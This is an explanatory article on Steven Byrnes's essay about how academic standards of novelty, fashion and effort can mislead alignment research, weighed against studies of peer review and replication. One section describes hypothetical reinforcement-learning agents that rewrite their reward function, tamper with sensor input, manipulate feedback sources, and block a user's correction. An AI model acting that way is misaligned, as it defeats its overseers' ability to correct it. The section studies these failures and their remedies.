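# Steven Byrnes on how academic standards of good work can mislead alignment research

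## What does Byrnes argue?

"Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia" is an essay by Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. He posted it on 11 March 2024 on LessWrong, a public discussion site where much alignment research first appears, and on the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement. Byrnes argues that academics judge work by an intuitive picture of what a good paper looks like, which leads them to reward novelty, fashionable topics and visible effort over truth, importance and clarity.

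Byrnes opens by calling the essay a "not-terribly-informed rant" written in his free time. That is a fair description, since his evidence is mostly anecdote, much of it from his own years in physics, and he collected no data. He spends one part on each of the three preferences, adds a fourth part of general remarks, and closes with what he calls a homework problem for the reader. Most of the essay is about academia at large. He brings in alignment with two papers that he uses as examples, a half-joking passage on how to interest mathematicians in the field, and a short argument near the end about how researchers choose what to work on.

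Byrnes finished a physics PhD at Berkeley in 2012, spent three years at Harvard as a postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate), and then worked for six years as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory near Boston. He began working on alignment full time in March 2021, first on grants and later at the research nonprofit Astera, where he was still a research fellow in September 2026. His work starts from neuroscience. In a fifteen-post series, revised in January 2026 as *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that the brain combines large learning algorithms with specific evolved reflexes, and he applies this picture to the safety of artificial general intelligence. He publishes mainly as blog posts, including nineteen on LessWrong between January and August 2026. He knows academic physics firsthand, but had been out of it for nine years when he wrote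 the essay.

By "an aesthetic" he means an I-know-it-when-I-see-it sense of what a finished paper or project is supposed to look like. The word covers surface matters, such as proper formatting, and also deeper ones, such as whether a theory is elegant. Having an aesthetic is no fault in itself. Anyone who picks a project before knowing how it will turn out needs some idea of what a good result would be. His complaint is about three particular ones:

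- The novelty aesthetic is a preference for results that are new, surprising or clever.
- The topicality aesthetic (or "trendiness", when he is feeling cynical) is a preference for work on questions that respected peers currently find exciting.
- The effort aesthetic is a preference for work that visibly took skill and labour, whether or not the labour helped.

### Papers, grants and jobs

A shared taste could have so much force because of how academic careers work. Researchers submit their papers to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. In peer review, the editors send each paper to a few other researchers in the same field, usually anonymous, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Accepted papers go on the researcher's CV, which is used in applications for jobs and grants. Grants pay for the equipment, students and sometimes salaries needed to produce more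 papers. A researcher who fails at one of these stages therefore has less to show at the next.

Much the same people judge the work at all of them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, typically sends each proposal to outside experts in its field, according to its *How We Make Funding Decisions*. The experts assess the proposal's "intellectual merit" (its potential to advance knowledge) and "broader impacts" (its potential to benefit society). The agency then weighs their advice along with other factors, such as whether the project is risky but might transform its field. At the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, applications go through two rounds of review, mostly by scientists from outside the government, before an institute's director gives final approval, according to the American Institute of Physics.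 Usefulness to society is therefore among NSF's official criteria, but the researcher's peers still judge how useful a project looks.

Reviewers advise and officials decide, and how closely officials should follow the advice has become a political dispute in the United States. AIP reports that a 2025 order lets agencies treat peer review as advisory only and says they should not routinely defer to it. But in November 2026 NSF dropped, for now, a plan to align its own grantmaking with a later White House proposal, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. Byrnes wrote before these events, about a system in which peers' opinions mostly prevailed.

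### How a shared picture takes hold

Byrnes writes that, outside commercially relevant work, success for research scientists and philosophers is "≈100% determined by" whether they impress their peers, since that is how they win promotions, grants and prizes. He concludes that if a physicist makes great progress on a question that the prestigious people in the field don't care about, the effect on the physicist's career is roughly the same as if those people had all called the work lousy.

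The figure is wrong if taken literally. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, gathered 532 policies for promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. They estimate that 97% of such policies consider research outputs and 79% consider funding, which fits Byrnes's account well enough. But 93% also consider teaching and 75% consider mentoring, and a lecturer can do both well without impressing anyone at another university.

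A list of criteria doesn't show how heavily each one counts, however. Schimanski, Alperin and colleagues (2018), in *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, reviewed the literature and concluded that over recent decades universities have generally come to value research more, at the expense of teaching and service. Committees also rely on peer opinion when they count things. About 61% of the policies that Lim and colleagues studied refer to the number of publications, and each publication counted was once approved by reviewers. Lim and colleagues similarly describe citations as reflecting social networks and accumulating many subjective decisions. So "≈100%" is too high as a description of the written rules. It is probably much closer as a description of what gets somebody a research post at a prestigious university, though none of these figures measures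 that directly.

Byrnes next argues that peers tacitly agree on what good work looks like. If reviewers all had different tastes, a researcher could do little better than follow their own judgement and hope for a sympathetic reader. Shared tastes give researchers a definite standard to aim for, which students learn by watching which papers get accepted and which colleagues get hired.

Byrnes thinks people tend to buy into academic standards of good work and see them as the obviously correct way to judge success, although they are products of a particular culture. In his view, people generally become aware of such a standard only when they rebel against it. He imagines a scientist protesting that a topic is simply important, not trendy, just as a clothing designer might protest that a dress is simply beautiful, not trendy. He also recalls telling a friend in the construction industry that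 later generations would find all-glass office buildings typical of the 2020s. The friend gave him a look, as if it were an entirely new thought that current buildings followed a style and weren't just the sensible way to build.

This part of the argument is plausible but needs the most care, because it makes disagreement hard to interpret. A scientist who says "this isn't fashion, it's important" might be blind to a fashion or might be right. On Byrnes's account, the scientist would say this in either case, so the protest isn't evidence for or against him. Settling the question requires looking at the particular work and asking whether the novelty, the topic or the labour served a purpose.

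### Why one person cannot easily opt out

Byrnes says that a researcher who sees that academic standards can mislead, and decides to ignore them, faces a "lemons problem". The term comes from economics, where a lemon is a bad used car that a buyer can't tell from a good one. When someone fails by the usual measures, onlookers can't tell whether that person could have succeeded but chose other goals, or is less skilful or hardworking than others.

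To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten researchers have no prestigious papers. Two of them could have written such papers but chose to do something else, and the other eight tried and couldn't. An employer who would like to hire one of the two sees ten similar CVs from people who all say, perhaps sincerely, that they were pursuing more important things. If an able researcher is worth 100 to the employer and a less able one 40, the average applicant from this group is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. If nine in ten of the applicants with prestigious papers are able, their average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, so the employer hires from that group.

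If one of the two gives up and goes back to writing prestigious papers, the other is the only able researcher left in a group of nine. The group's average value falls to about 47, which makes things worse for the one who stayed. When that researcher leaves too, the average falls to 40 and the employer's suspicion becomes correct.

Nobody in this example has to believe in the aesthetic. The employer may privately think that prestigious papers are a silly thing to want and still use them to separate people who can do difficult work from people who can't. So a standard can persist after everyone has lost enthusiasm for it, and telling individual researchers to be braver would not do much. The employer could avoid relying on the standard by reading applicants' work closely, but that takes the time and expertise that looking at the CV was meant to save. A researcher could succeed by the usual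 standard before departing from it. Byrnes more or less did this himself, completing a Berkeley doctorate and a Harvard postdoc before he began to publish on a forum.

### Research taste

Byrnes's most important point for alignment is a brief one about "research taste", which people on LessWrong often talk about developing. He defines it as the ability to find research directions that will lead to successful projects. If a researcher is wrong about what a successful project looks like, their taste will be wrong too, or, as he puts it, "optimized towards a bad target".

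A doctoral student develops research taste by picking projects, seeing how they go, and slowly getting better at guessing in advance which will go well. If the student measures success by acceptance at a good conference, the student gets better at predicting acceptance. Such a student might have to choose between writing a short, clear account of a way AI systems might go wrong, which a few people already half understand, and developing a new training method with a table of results. The student will feel drawn to the training method and will take this feeling for good judgement about research, without thinking about their career. By then, removing the incentive might not help, because the student could move to an organisation that doesn't care about journals and still choose the same sort of project.

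Byrnes infers this from a definition. He doesn't measure any harm to alignment research, either by counting misdirected projects or by comparing researchers who trained in universities with those who didn't. The inference also depends on people having only one idea of success, and some clearly have two. As a graduate student, Byrnes himself put careful work into a side project that he knew would do nothing for his career. Academic training may not distort the taste of someone who can keep "this will impress reviewers" separate from "this will help". Nobody knows how many alignment researchers can do that.

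Byrnes later made a point, for another purpose, that gives a reason to take the worry more seriously in alignment than in other fields. In *Tales of rebellion against externally opaque meritocracies* (2026), he observes that reasoning well about superintelligent AI doesn't enable someone to produce an easily checked result that would prove their skill to outsiders. In a field like biology, further experiments eventually show who was right. Where that kind of correction is weak, a mistaken idea of good work can last longer, so it matters more that researchers start with the right one.

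That later essay also shows that Byrnes does not object to peer judgement as such. In it he defends the string theorists, physicists working on a candidate theory of gravity and matter, who by the 2000s were rating one another's papers by measures that outsiders could not follow. He thinks they were mostly judging well, and that critics who saw only a self-serving clique did damage. (One commenter who had worked on related mathematics disputed his history, and thought that string theorists themselves had become disappointed that the theory had so little contact with experiment.) The two essays are compatible because a closed group of experts can have good or bad standards, and in 2024 he criticised three that he considered bad.

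He also qualifies his argument in the 2024 essay. He says that work that takes conspicuous effort is sometimes the best way to figure out something important, but he wants people to count the effort itself as a drawback. He doesn't think the problem is limited to universities, and he gives the example of investors who judge start-ups by how well the pitch fits a familiar kind of story. He is also sure that there are many more such aesthetics than the three he describes. He noticed those three because they had always annoyed him, so by his own account of blindness he has probably missed others, including some he holds himself. As a homework problem, he asks readers which aesthetics they use to recognise success in their own writing and projects, and what distortions those might cause.

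## Do academics reward the new and fashionable over the true and useful?

Byrnes's main example of the novelty aesthetic comes from psychology. Suppose a psychologist wants to say something that is true, important and about everyday life. People have watched themselves and one another for thousands of years, so somebody has probably noticed it already, if only in a proverb, and readers will find it obvious once they see it written down. Both facts count against the paper, because reviewers want results that are new and surprising. Byrnes concludes that, short of a once-in-a-generation insight, an ambitious psychologist has to drop one of the three conditions:

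- Without everyday life, the psychologist can study things about which nobody has intuitions, such as reaction times measured in milliseconds. Byrnes thinks there is a lot of good work of this kind.
- Without importance, the psychologist can use very large samples to measure very small effects that hardly anyone should care about.
- Without truth, the options run from p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting whichever one gives a significant result) to inventing data. Byrnes jokes that this is the way to TED talks and consulting fees.

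The three conditions don't quite imply that a finding will look obvious. "Opposites attract" and "birds of a feather flock together" both sound obvious, so a study that showed which is right about marriages would tell people something they didn't know. People also can't observe some facts about their own daily lives, such as how their child would have turned out at a different school.

The argument works better for habits of mind that people can notice in themselves, such as Byrnes's own examples of motivated reasoning (arguing oneself towards the conclusion one wants) and scope neglect (caring about as much for two thousand victims as for two hundred thousand). But academics have published plenty on both. "The Case for Motivated Reasoning", Ziva Kunda's well-known review, appeared in a leading psychology journal in 1990. Byrnes could answer that this was a rare exception, and he advises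 readers to skip the literature anyway and learn the subject from a popular book. A more defensible version of his claim would be that journals will publish an early statement of an everyday truth but rarely publish the tenth, even if it is the clearest.

### Does it pay to be wrong?

The joke about dropping truth can be roughly checked against data. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. In the psychology project, 97% of the original experiments had reported a significant effect, but only 39% of the repeats found one. Across all three projects, papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. After a failure became public, only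 12% of new citations mentioned it.

Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted fairly well which findings would fail to replicate, so it is odd that expert reviewers accepted these papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors relax their standards when a result is interesting enough, which is close to what Byrnes believes, but they say they can't test this with their data.

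Other evidence makes the citation premium look less general. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, a modelling study, reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failure reduced their citations by an average of 14% over 14 years. In systems biology, reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 received an average of 3.4 more citations than irreproducible ones, according to *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*.

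Being wrong doesn't reliably bring a paper more citations, but in psychology being right doesn't seem to help much either. Losing 14% of citations after a failed replication is a weak deterrent, since the loss comes years later and only if someone runs the replication. This is milder than Byrnes's joke, but still bad for a reader who wants to know what is true.

### Useful work with nothing new in it

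Byrnes has a better case when the work is sound but lacks a new result. A solar cell is a stack of thin layers, and its designer needs to know how much light each layer absorbs. This is complicated because some light reflects at each boundary, and the reflected waves strengthen or cancel one another. The method for calculating the absorption is college-level physics, probably more than a century old. But when Byrnes was a graduate student, all the explanations he could find had typos and all the programs had bugs. He wrote a careful derivation, "Multilayer optical calculations", and released code with it. He treated this as a hobby and left it out of his dissertation, but he now thinks it probably did far more for solar-cell research than his official solar projects did.

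He may well be right, but he offers no measurement. Citations would be a poor measure, since an engineer can run a program for years without citing anybody.

He also describes working hard to settle controversies in the literature, only to find that one side had been right about everything. He couldn't use this to advance his career, because he saw no way to publish a paper saying that some twenty-year-old articles were correct and their critics mistaken. He adds that academics often decide a paper is wrong but very rarely say so in public, partly because a formal reply is slow and miserable to write, and partly because "this paper is wrong" doesn't sound like an exciting insight.

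People in other fields make similar complaints. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026), a critique of publishing in software engineering research, quotes one researcher who admits that the community is reluctant to accept replications, or even further evidence in areas that already have a single study, because "we believe these are not new results". But it also quotes researchers who complain that reviewers insist on thorough, conventional evaluation and turn away new ideas. The two groups presumably disagree because each is thinking of its own rejected papers.

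Byrnes's most substantial supporting example is a quote from a 2018 interview with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had expected that development economists had worked out which charities help the most people for the least money, but he found that they had done very little of this. For example, there might be one study of deworming and almost no attempts to replicate it.

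He ran into the same problem with research on prisons. Open Philanthropy was funding campaigns to reduce imprisonment in the United States, and asked David Roodman, an economist on its staff, to check that their success wouldn't raise crime. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies and obtained or rebuilt the data and code for eight. He found significant problems in seven of the eight, and four needed major reinterpretation. He concluded that longer sentences hardly deter anyone, and that prison prevents crime while people are inside but tends to make them commit more crime after release. His best estimate, which he calls uncertain, was that at current US margins these effects cancel out, so locking up fewer people would leave crime outside prison unchanged.

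Karnofsky says that many journals rejected the review, starting with the most prestigious. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists Roodman's review as a working paper, and no journal version seems to exist. Low quality doesn't seem to be the reason for the rejections. *Do longer prison sentences reduce crime?*, a later survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts it among only three "really high-quality" reviews of the subject.

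The review is an awkward example of the novelty aesthetic, however, because Karnofsky describes it as "completely novel" and its conclusion differed from what a reader of the abstracts would have expected. By the standard that Byrnes describes, journals should have liked it. Karnofsky doesn't give their reasons, but its length of about 135 pages can't have helped. Academics do write such reviews too, and a team of criminology and statistics professors produced one of the other two on the blog's list.

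The case better supports Roodman's own conclusion that the checking social science journals do falls short of what policymakers need. He found serious problems in seven of the eight papers he reanalysed, even though they came from a group he had picked for its credible methods. Someone has to redo the analysis to find such problems, and in this case it took a foundation with money at stake to pay for that work.

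### What counts as novel?

Several studies of peer review appear to contradict Byrnes, because they find that reviewers penalise novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, drawn at random from a pool of 150, for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

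To measure novelty, they had a librarian give each proposal standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never occurred together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 10 of them were new, its share would be about 15%. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the expected score by 2.67 points, with other characteristics held constant. That is a large effect, about one standard deviation in the scores.

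But most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a bit more novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues could randomize who evaluated each proposal but not how novel it was, so they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes similar findings from large funders. Applicants to the European Research Council with a record of risky work were less likely to win funding, and a Swiss programme gave lower ratings to scientists who did novel work.

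Journals seem to behave differently. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They looked at the pairs of journals cited in each manuscript and measured how rarely other papers cite each pair together. They based a manuscript's novelty score on its most unusual pairs and its conventionality score on the pairs in the middle of its range.

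The average acceptance rate was 32%. The most novel fifth of manuscripts had a rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, but the most conventional fifth had a rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional. A manuscript could score high on both, and those that did, by adding a few unusual combinations to a familiar base, generally fared best. Most of the preference for novelty came from editors, since reviewers had no strong preference either way. The editors of *Cell* accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often than the least novel, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

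The researchers could score only manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere, which excluded about half of *Cell*'s rejections. If the strangest rejected manuscripts were among those excluded, the true preference for novelty would be smaller than these figures indicate.

Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from a model by Gross and Bergstrom for why grant reviewers punish the surprising ideas that editors reward. A surprising idea is by definition one that reviewers are inclined to doubt. Researchers can answer that doubt with results in a finished paper, but they have none yet when they write a proposal.

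Novel papers can also take longer to be recognized after publication. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) examined more than a million papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Compared with papers that had no new pair, the most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the field's most-cited papers over 14 years. But they appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited) and were less likely to be among the most cited in their first three years. A postdoc on a three-year contract would have to look for the next job before the extra citations arrived.

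The novelty Byrnes has in mind is a reviewer's feeling that a paper adds something new and surprising to a discussion the reviewer already follows. None of these studies quite measures that. A psychology experiment with an astonishing result might cite only psychology journals, and would then count as unoriginal, while a dull paper that applies a routine statistical method to an unusual subject might score very well. A 2017 essay in the journal *eLife*, *How should novelty be valued in science?*, comes closer to his sense, though it is one more opinion from inside academia. It argues that funders and editors increasingly value work "deemed novel", and that "incremental" findings end up in second- and third-tier journals.

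These accounts can both be true if reviewers turn down papers with nothing new in them, like Byrnes's thin-film notes, and also papers so unfamiliar that they can't judge them. Boudreau and colleagues' scores fit this pattern, rising with novelty and then falling. In that case, Byrnes is right about papers with little novelty, while the studies that find a bias against novelty are mostly about highly novel ones. The bias Byrnes describes is harder to study because researchers who expect a clear restatement of known facts to be rejected will mostly not submit one, so journals will have no record of it.

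### Fashionable topics

In his years in physics, Byrnes got a strong sense that everybody tacitly knew which topics were hot and competed to do something interesting within them. When he was a graduate student, two hot topics were solar cells and multiferroics, materials with both magnetic and electrical order that people hoped to use in computer memory. His adviser, who ran a multiferroics group, bought a lamp, put some multiferroics under it, and found that they turned light into electricity. Many materials do this, and these didn't do it especially well or hold much practical promise, but the result combined two hot topics. Byrnes co-authored two of the resulting papers, which had about 600 and 1,700 citations when he wrote the essay, and he says that everyone involved got plenty of funding and promotions.

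His second story is about the name "metasurfaces". Diffractive optical elements, which steer light with fine surface patterns, had long ago passed from academic physicists to industrial engineers. Better manufacturing and design tools later made them worth a second look, and the researchers who revisited them called their devices metasurfaces. The name sounded like the next step after metamaterials, a popular class of artificial materials that few groups could make. Metasurfaces were easy to make, and many groups began working on them. Byrnes is confident that the same results under the old name would not have started a boom.

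Byrnes admits that he leaves parts out and tells this as a story of crass marketing, though he thinks it was mostly a happy accident. His account also contains a less cynical explanation, which is that new tools had made an old idea productive again and many laboratories could afford to join in. The name may only have drawn attention to the idea.

There is some evidence that papers benefit from a connection to familiar work. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that readers in a crowded field can't judge each new idea on its merits, so they classify it by how it relates to papers they already know, and authors learn to present their work that way. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers took 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers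 a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Across subjects, the list of the 50 most-cited papers also changes much less from year to year in large fields than in small ones.

A list that hardly changes isn't quite fashion, but Chu and Evans have one result that looks more like it. In 1980, a paper that eventually made it into the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a field of 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field of 100,000. In the big fields, a paper seems to catch on at once or never. But fields tend to age as they grow, and the data can't fully rule out that something other than size, such as age, is the cause.

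Presentation matters too, including in machine learning, the academic field closest to much alignment work. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied 28,358 submissions to the conference ICLR and found that acceptance depended on more than novelty. Papers with clearer writing and balanced visual presentation, for example, were more likely to be accepted. This suggests that reviewers value clarity more than Byrnes implies, though authors who write clearly may also do better research.

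Promotional language seems to help mainly highly innovative papers. In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) compared 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* with their reviews. They found that stronger promotional language was associated with more positive evaluations of highly innovative papers, but with disagreement among reviewers about the novelty of moderately innovative ones. All of these papers had been accepted, so the study can't show whether hype helps weak papers get accepted. The findings do fit the more charitable reading of the metasurface story.

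Byrnes suggests a way for researchers to check whether they are following fashion. The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues, "What are the important problems of your field?" Byrnes would follow up with "Are you sure?" and then ask which problems would most impress the colleagues they look up to if solved. If the two lists overlap heavily, he thinks they should suspect that they are aiming to impress. Finally, he would ask what they mean by "important" and, if they hadn't already settled that, what they were doing when they answered Hamming's question.

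The overlap alone is weak evidence, because the lists ought to overlap even in a healthy field, where solving an important problem brings prestige. The question about criteria is more useful, because someone who can say what a solution would be good for has an answer that doesn't depend on what colleagues admire.

Byrnes applies this to AI safety by imagining someone who wants academics to work on a maths problem that matters for making advanced AI safe. He says that preventing human extinction isn't enough to motivate them. He suggests hinting at a beautiful result to a famous mathematician, who can then "discover" it and will have a stake in the subject. He also suggests making the problem sound connected to prestigious areas of mathematics and to future funding, ideally because it is. He calls the tips tongue-in-cheek and says he doesn't endorse manipulating people. He adds that he mostly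 doesn't do any of this himself, although he badly wants more neuroscientists to work on certain problems.

Even the honest version has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. Mathematicians who are drawn to a problem by its beauty will tend to work on its most beautiful parts, which may not be the part that matters for safety.

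## Do two alignment papers show that effort is rewarded for its own sake?

Byrnes explains the effort aesthetic by comparing academia with competitive gymnastics. Gymnasts have no goal except to impress the judges, so the judges learn to be impressed by conspicuously hard skills. Once too many gymnasts can do a skill perfectly, the judges lose interest and look for something harder. Byrnes thinks a weaker version of this happens in peer review.

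The comparison is limited, because a research paper is supposed to be useful to people other than its judges. Difficulty can also be a rough guide to usefulness, since people have often done the easy useful things already. Byrnes's rule that conspicuous effort should count against a project is compatible with this, since the project's usefulness may well outweigh the effort. The rule is clearly right about the effort a paper demands of its readers. If a hundred people each spend three hours on a paper whose point they could have grasped in ten minutes, they lose more than 280 hours in total.

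His evidence that academics do the opposite consists of two papers from AI alignment.

### The easy problem of wireheading

"Wireheading" means getting reward by interfering with whatever produces it, without doing the task. The name recalls 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep.

The AI version concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to choose actions that bring it the most reward, as calculated by a piece of code called the reward function. Suppose that doing the task earns a reward of 10, and that the agent could also rewrite the reward function to give 1,000. An agent that maximises its predicted future reward will rewrite the function. The remedy is to have the agent score each possible future with its current reward function. Rewriting the function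 then scores 0, because the task is still undone, and doing the task scores 10, so the agent does the task.

Abram Demski's blog post *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains this in a few sentences. Demski calls it the "easy problem of wireheading". The hard problem arises when the agent has to learn what a person wants, because manipulating the person may then be easier than satisfying them.

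Byrnes contrasts those sentences with a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) present the same remedy, which they call "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function). Byrnes says the paper is 36 pages long, which fits a March 2021 revision, though the original August 2019 version had more than fifty. He says the upshot was basically the same idea as in the blog post, but that the post could not possibly have been published in a form that counts on a CV because it looks too simple.

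But the idea wasn't new in either place. Everitt and Hutter credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing the remedy in 2007. Demski took the term "observation-utility" agents from Daniel Dewey, who introduced agents of this kind in a six-page conference paper in 2011. So a short statement of something very close to this idea appeared in a citable publication when the idea was new. The obstacle in 2018 may have been that Demski was restating it, in which case the example mostly illustrates the novelty aesthetic.

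### What the extra pages contain

Byrnes was kinder to the paper when it came out. In a forum comment in August 2019, he pointed out that it solved Demski's easy problem, but offered the authors "kudos" for progress on putting the principle into practice. One of them thanked him and said they should have mentioned the connection. In the paper's terms, the easy problem is "reward function tampering" and the hard problem is "feedback tampering". The author added that the paper also covers a problem outside Demski's distinction, in which the agent tampers with the input to the reward function, for example by gluing a picture in front of its camera.

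Demski's post discusses something similar under another heading. He imagines a system that learns to recognise finished bridges and then plays itself a video of bridge-building. One remedy he considers is to apply the test to the system's model of the world instead of to what the camera shows. This is close to the paper's "belief-based rewards", so the post overlaps with the paper more than even Byrnes's comparison suggests.

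The paper's most useful addition is its account of what happens when somebody changes the reward function for a good reason. Suppose an agent's reward function gives it 10 a day for collecting diamonds, and tonight its user plans to switch it to other work. The agent would lose 1 by blocking the switch. If it foresees that it will stop collecting diamonds after the switch, it expects a total of 10 for today and tomorrow from allowing the switch and 20 − 1 = 19 from blocking it, so it blocks the switch. If it instead plans as though it will keep collecting diamonds whatever happens, it expects 20 from allowing the switch and 19 from blocking it, so it allows the switch.

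Both agents follow Demski's rule, since both score the future with their present reward function. But one of them resists correction, which is among the things alignment researchers worry about most. Someone who had read only the few sentences in the blog post could easily build the agent that resists correction.

The more compliant agent has problems too. Everitt and Hutter imagine that it can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Even if it correctly predicts that the user will want only a million diamonds, it may start the process anyway, because its current reward function values every additional diamond.

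They work this out with causal influence diagrams, which are drawings with arrows from causes to effects. Roughly, an agent may have an incentive to tamper with something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to the agent's reward. The diagrams make it easier to see what the remedy assumes, for example that changing the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. That assumption could fail if other agents can read the function before deciding whether to make a deal, because changing it might then benefit the agent even by its present standards.

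The paper also tackles the hard problem, and its appendix gives a small example. A user wants diamonds, and an expert tells the agent so at the start. The agent then has two moves. It can use both to look for diamonds, with a 25% chance of success each time, or it can visit a fool who always says that the user wants rocks, and then collect a rock, which is easy. The first plan earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on average and the second earns 1, so an ordinary agent goes to the fool. An agent that judges every plan by the feedback it already has expects no reward for the rock, so it looks for diamonds.

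A formal treatment also gives other researchers something definite to compare their own work with. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) compared one such treatment with his own account of how an agent might influence what it learns about its goals.

The gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, is harder to defend as evidence. In a companion blog post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Hutter describe a gridworld where an agent can push words around to change which objects earn reward. A standard agent quickly learned to make rocks earn reward, because there were more rocks than diamonds. An agent that used current-RF optimization did not, and it collected diamonds much better. The researchers had designed that agent to have no reason to change the rule, so the result was close to guaranteed.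 The gridworld is a good illustration, and a few paragraphs in the blog post are enough to present it.

None of this work settles whether training a system with rewards produces one that tries to get reward. Some alignment researchers doubt that it does, and think both of Demski's problems rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. A less polished paper on that question might have been more useful than a thorough one on the remedy.

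Byrnes concedes that the extra pages added value, and claims only that the few sentences would have been at least as helpful for most of the paper's audience. The claim is plausible for readers who wanted the main idea, although nobody has asked them. But it is wrong for anyone who wanted to build such an agent, because the sentences leave out the choice that determines whether the agent accepts correction.

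The case also can't show that reviewers demanded the effort. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues posted their longest version online two years before the philosophy journal *Synthese* published the final, 33-page version in 2021. The paper seems to have got shorter before publication, though page sizes differ. Authors may still add material because they expect reviewers to want it.

### The assistance paper

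Byrnes's other example is "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" (2020), by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and eight colleagues. It compares two ways of getting a machine to do what somebody wants when nobody can write the goal down precisely. In reward learning, the machine first learns a reward function from human feedback and then acts on it. In assistance, it keeps learning what the person wants while it acts. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on related work, describes the standard version of assistance as a human and a robot acting at the same time, both trying to achieve what the human values.

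In the paper's example, a robot has to make a pie for someone who is busy and hasn't said which filling she wants. A reward-learning robot has to decide on the filling before it starts, so it must either guess or wait. An assistive robot can make the crust, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling once she is free. It can also skip questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does.

According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), training chatbots to produce highly rated single replies discourages them from asking clarifying questions. It can also reward deception, because people can be fooled into rating unhelpful actions highly.

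Byrnes liked the paper's point but thought it would have made "a nice little blog post". He wrote that the authors instead translated it into "academic-ese", with literature reviews and formal definitions, which took 22 pages. Reviewers panned it. By his account, they mostly objected that it wasn't surprising or novel enough, and he admits that the example may therefore belong with the novelty aesthetic. His only evidence about effort is one reviewer's complaint that "there were no computational results shown in the main paper". The reviewer didn't say what such results would have added. From this, Byrnes makes what he calls a strong guess that the reviewers were also unhappy with how little effort the paper displayed, even at 22 pages.

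Shah replied in the comments that a blog post for the same readers wouldn't have been much shorter than the main paper, because the point is subtle and needs most of the paper's content. He and his coauthors could have dropped the appendices, but then readers would have had to trust that the theorems were true. They could also have skipped the code, but coding the examples had improved them, and without the code people wouldn't have believed that deep reinforcement learning could solve such problems. Some still didn't believe it, or were at least very confused.

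Byrnes answered that he should have checked more carefully, and he added a correction and an apology to the essay. The paper's length therefore doesn't support his view. But Shah agreed with him about the reviews, and recalled being annoyed by them for similar reasons.

Shah's reply also brings out a distinction missing from Byrnes's rule, between effort that helps a reader check a particular claim and effort that mainly shows that the authors are skilful and hardworking. For example, a reader who doubts a theorem can go through the proof, and one who doubts that a method works can run the code. A reviewer who asks for computational results might want either kind of effort, and if the reviewer gives no reason, nobody else can tell which.

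The reviewer may have had a sensible worry and expressed it badly. An assistive robot has to plan around everything it might yet learn about the person, which can take a great deal of computation. Researchers were still working on this years later. *AssistanceZero* is about solving such problems at scale. In 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly. Russell co-authored that paper too. Byrnes is still right that a reviewer should say what the missing results would have shown.

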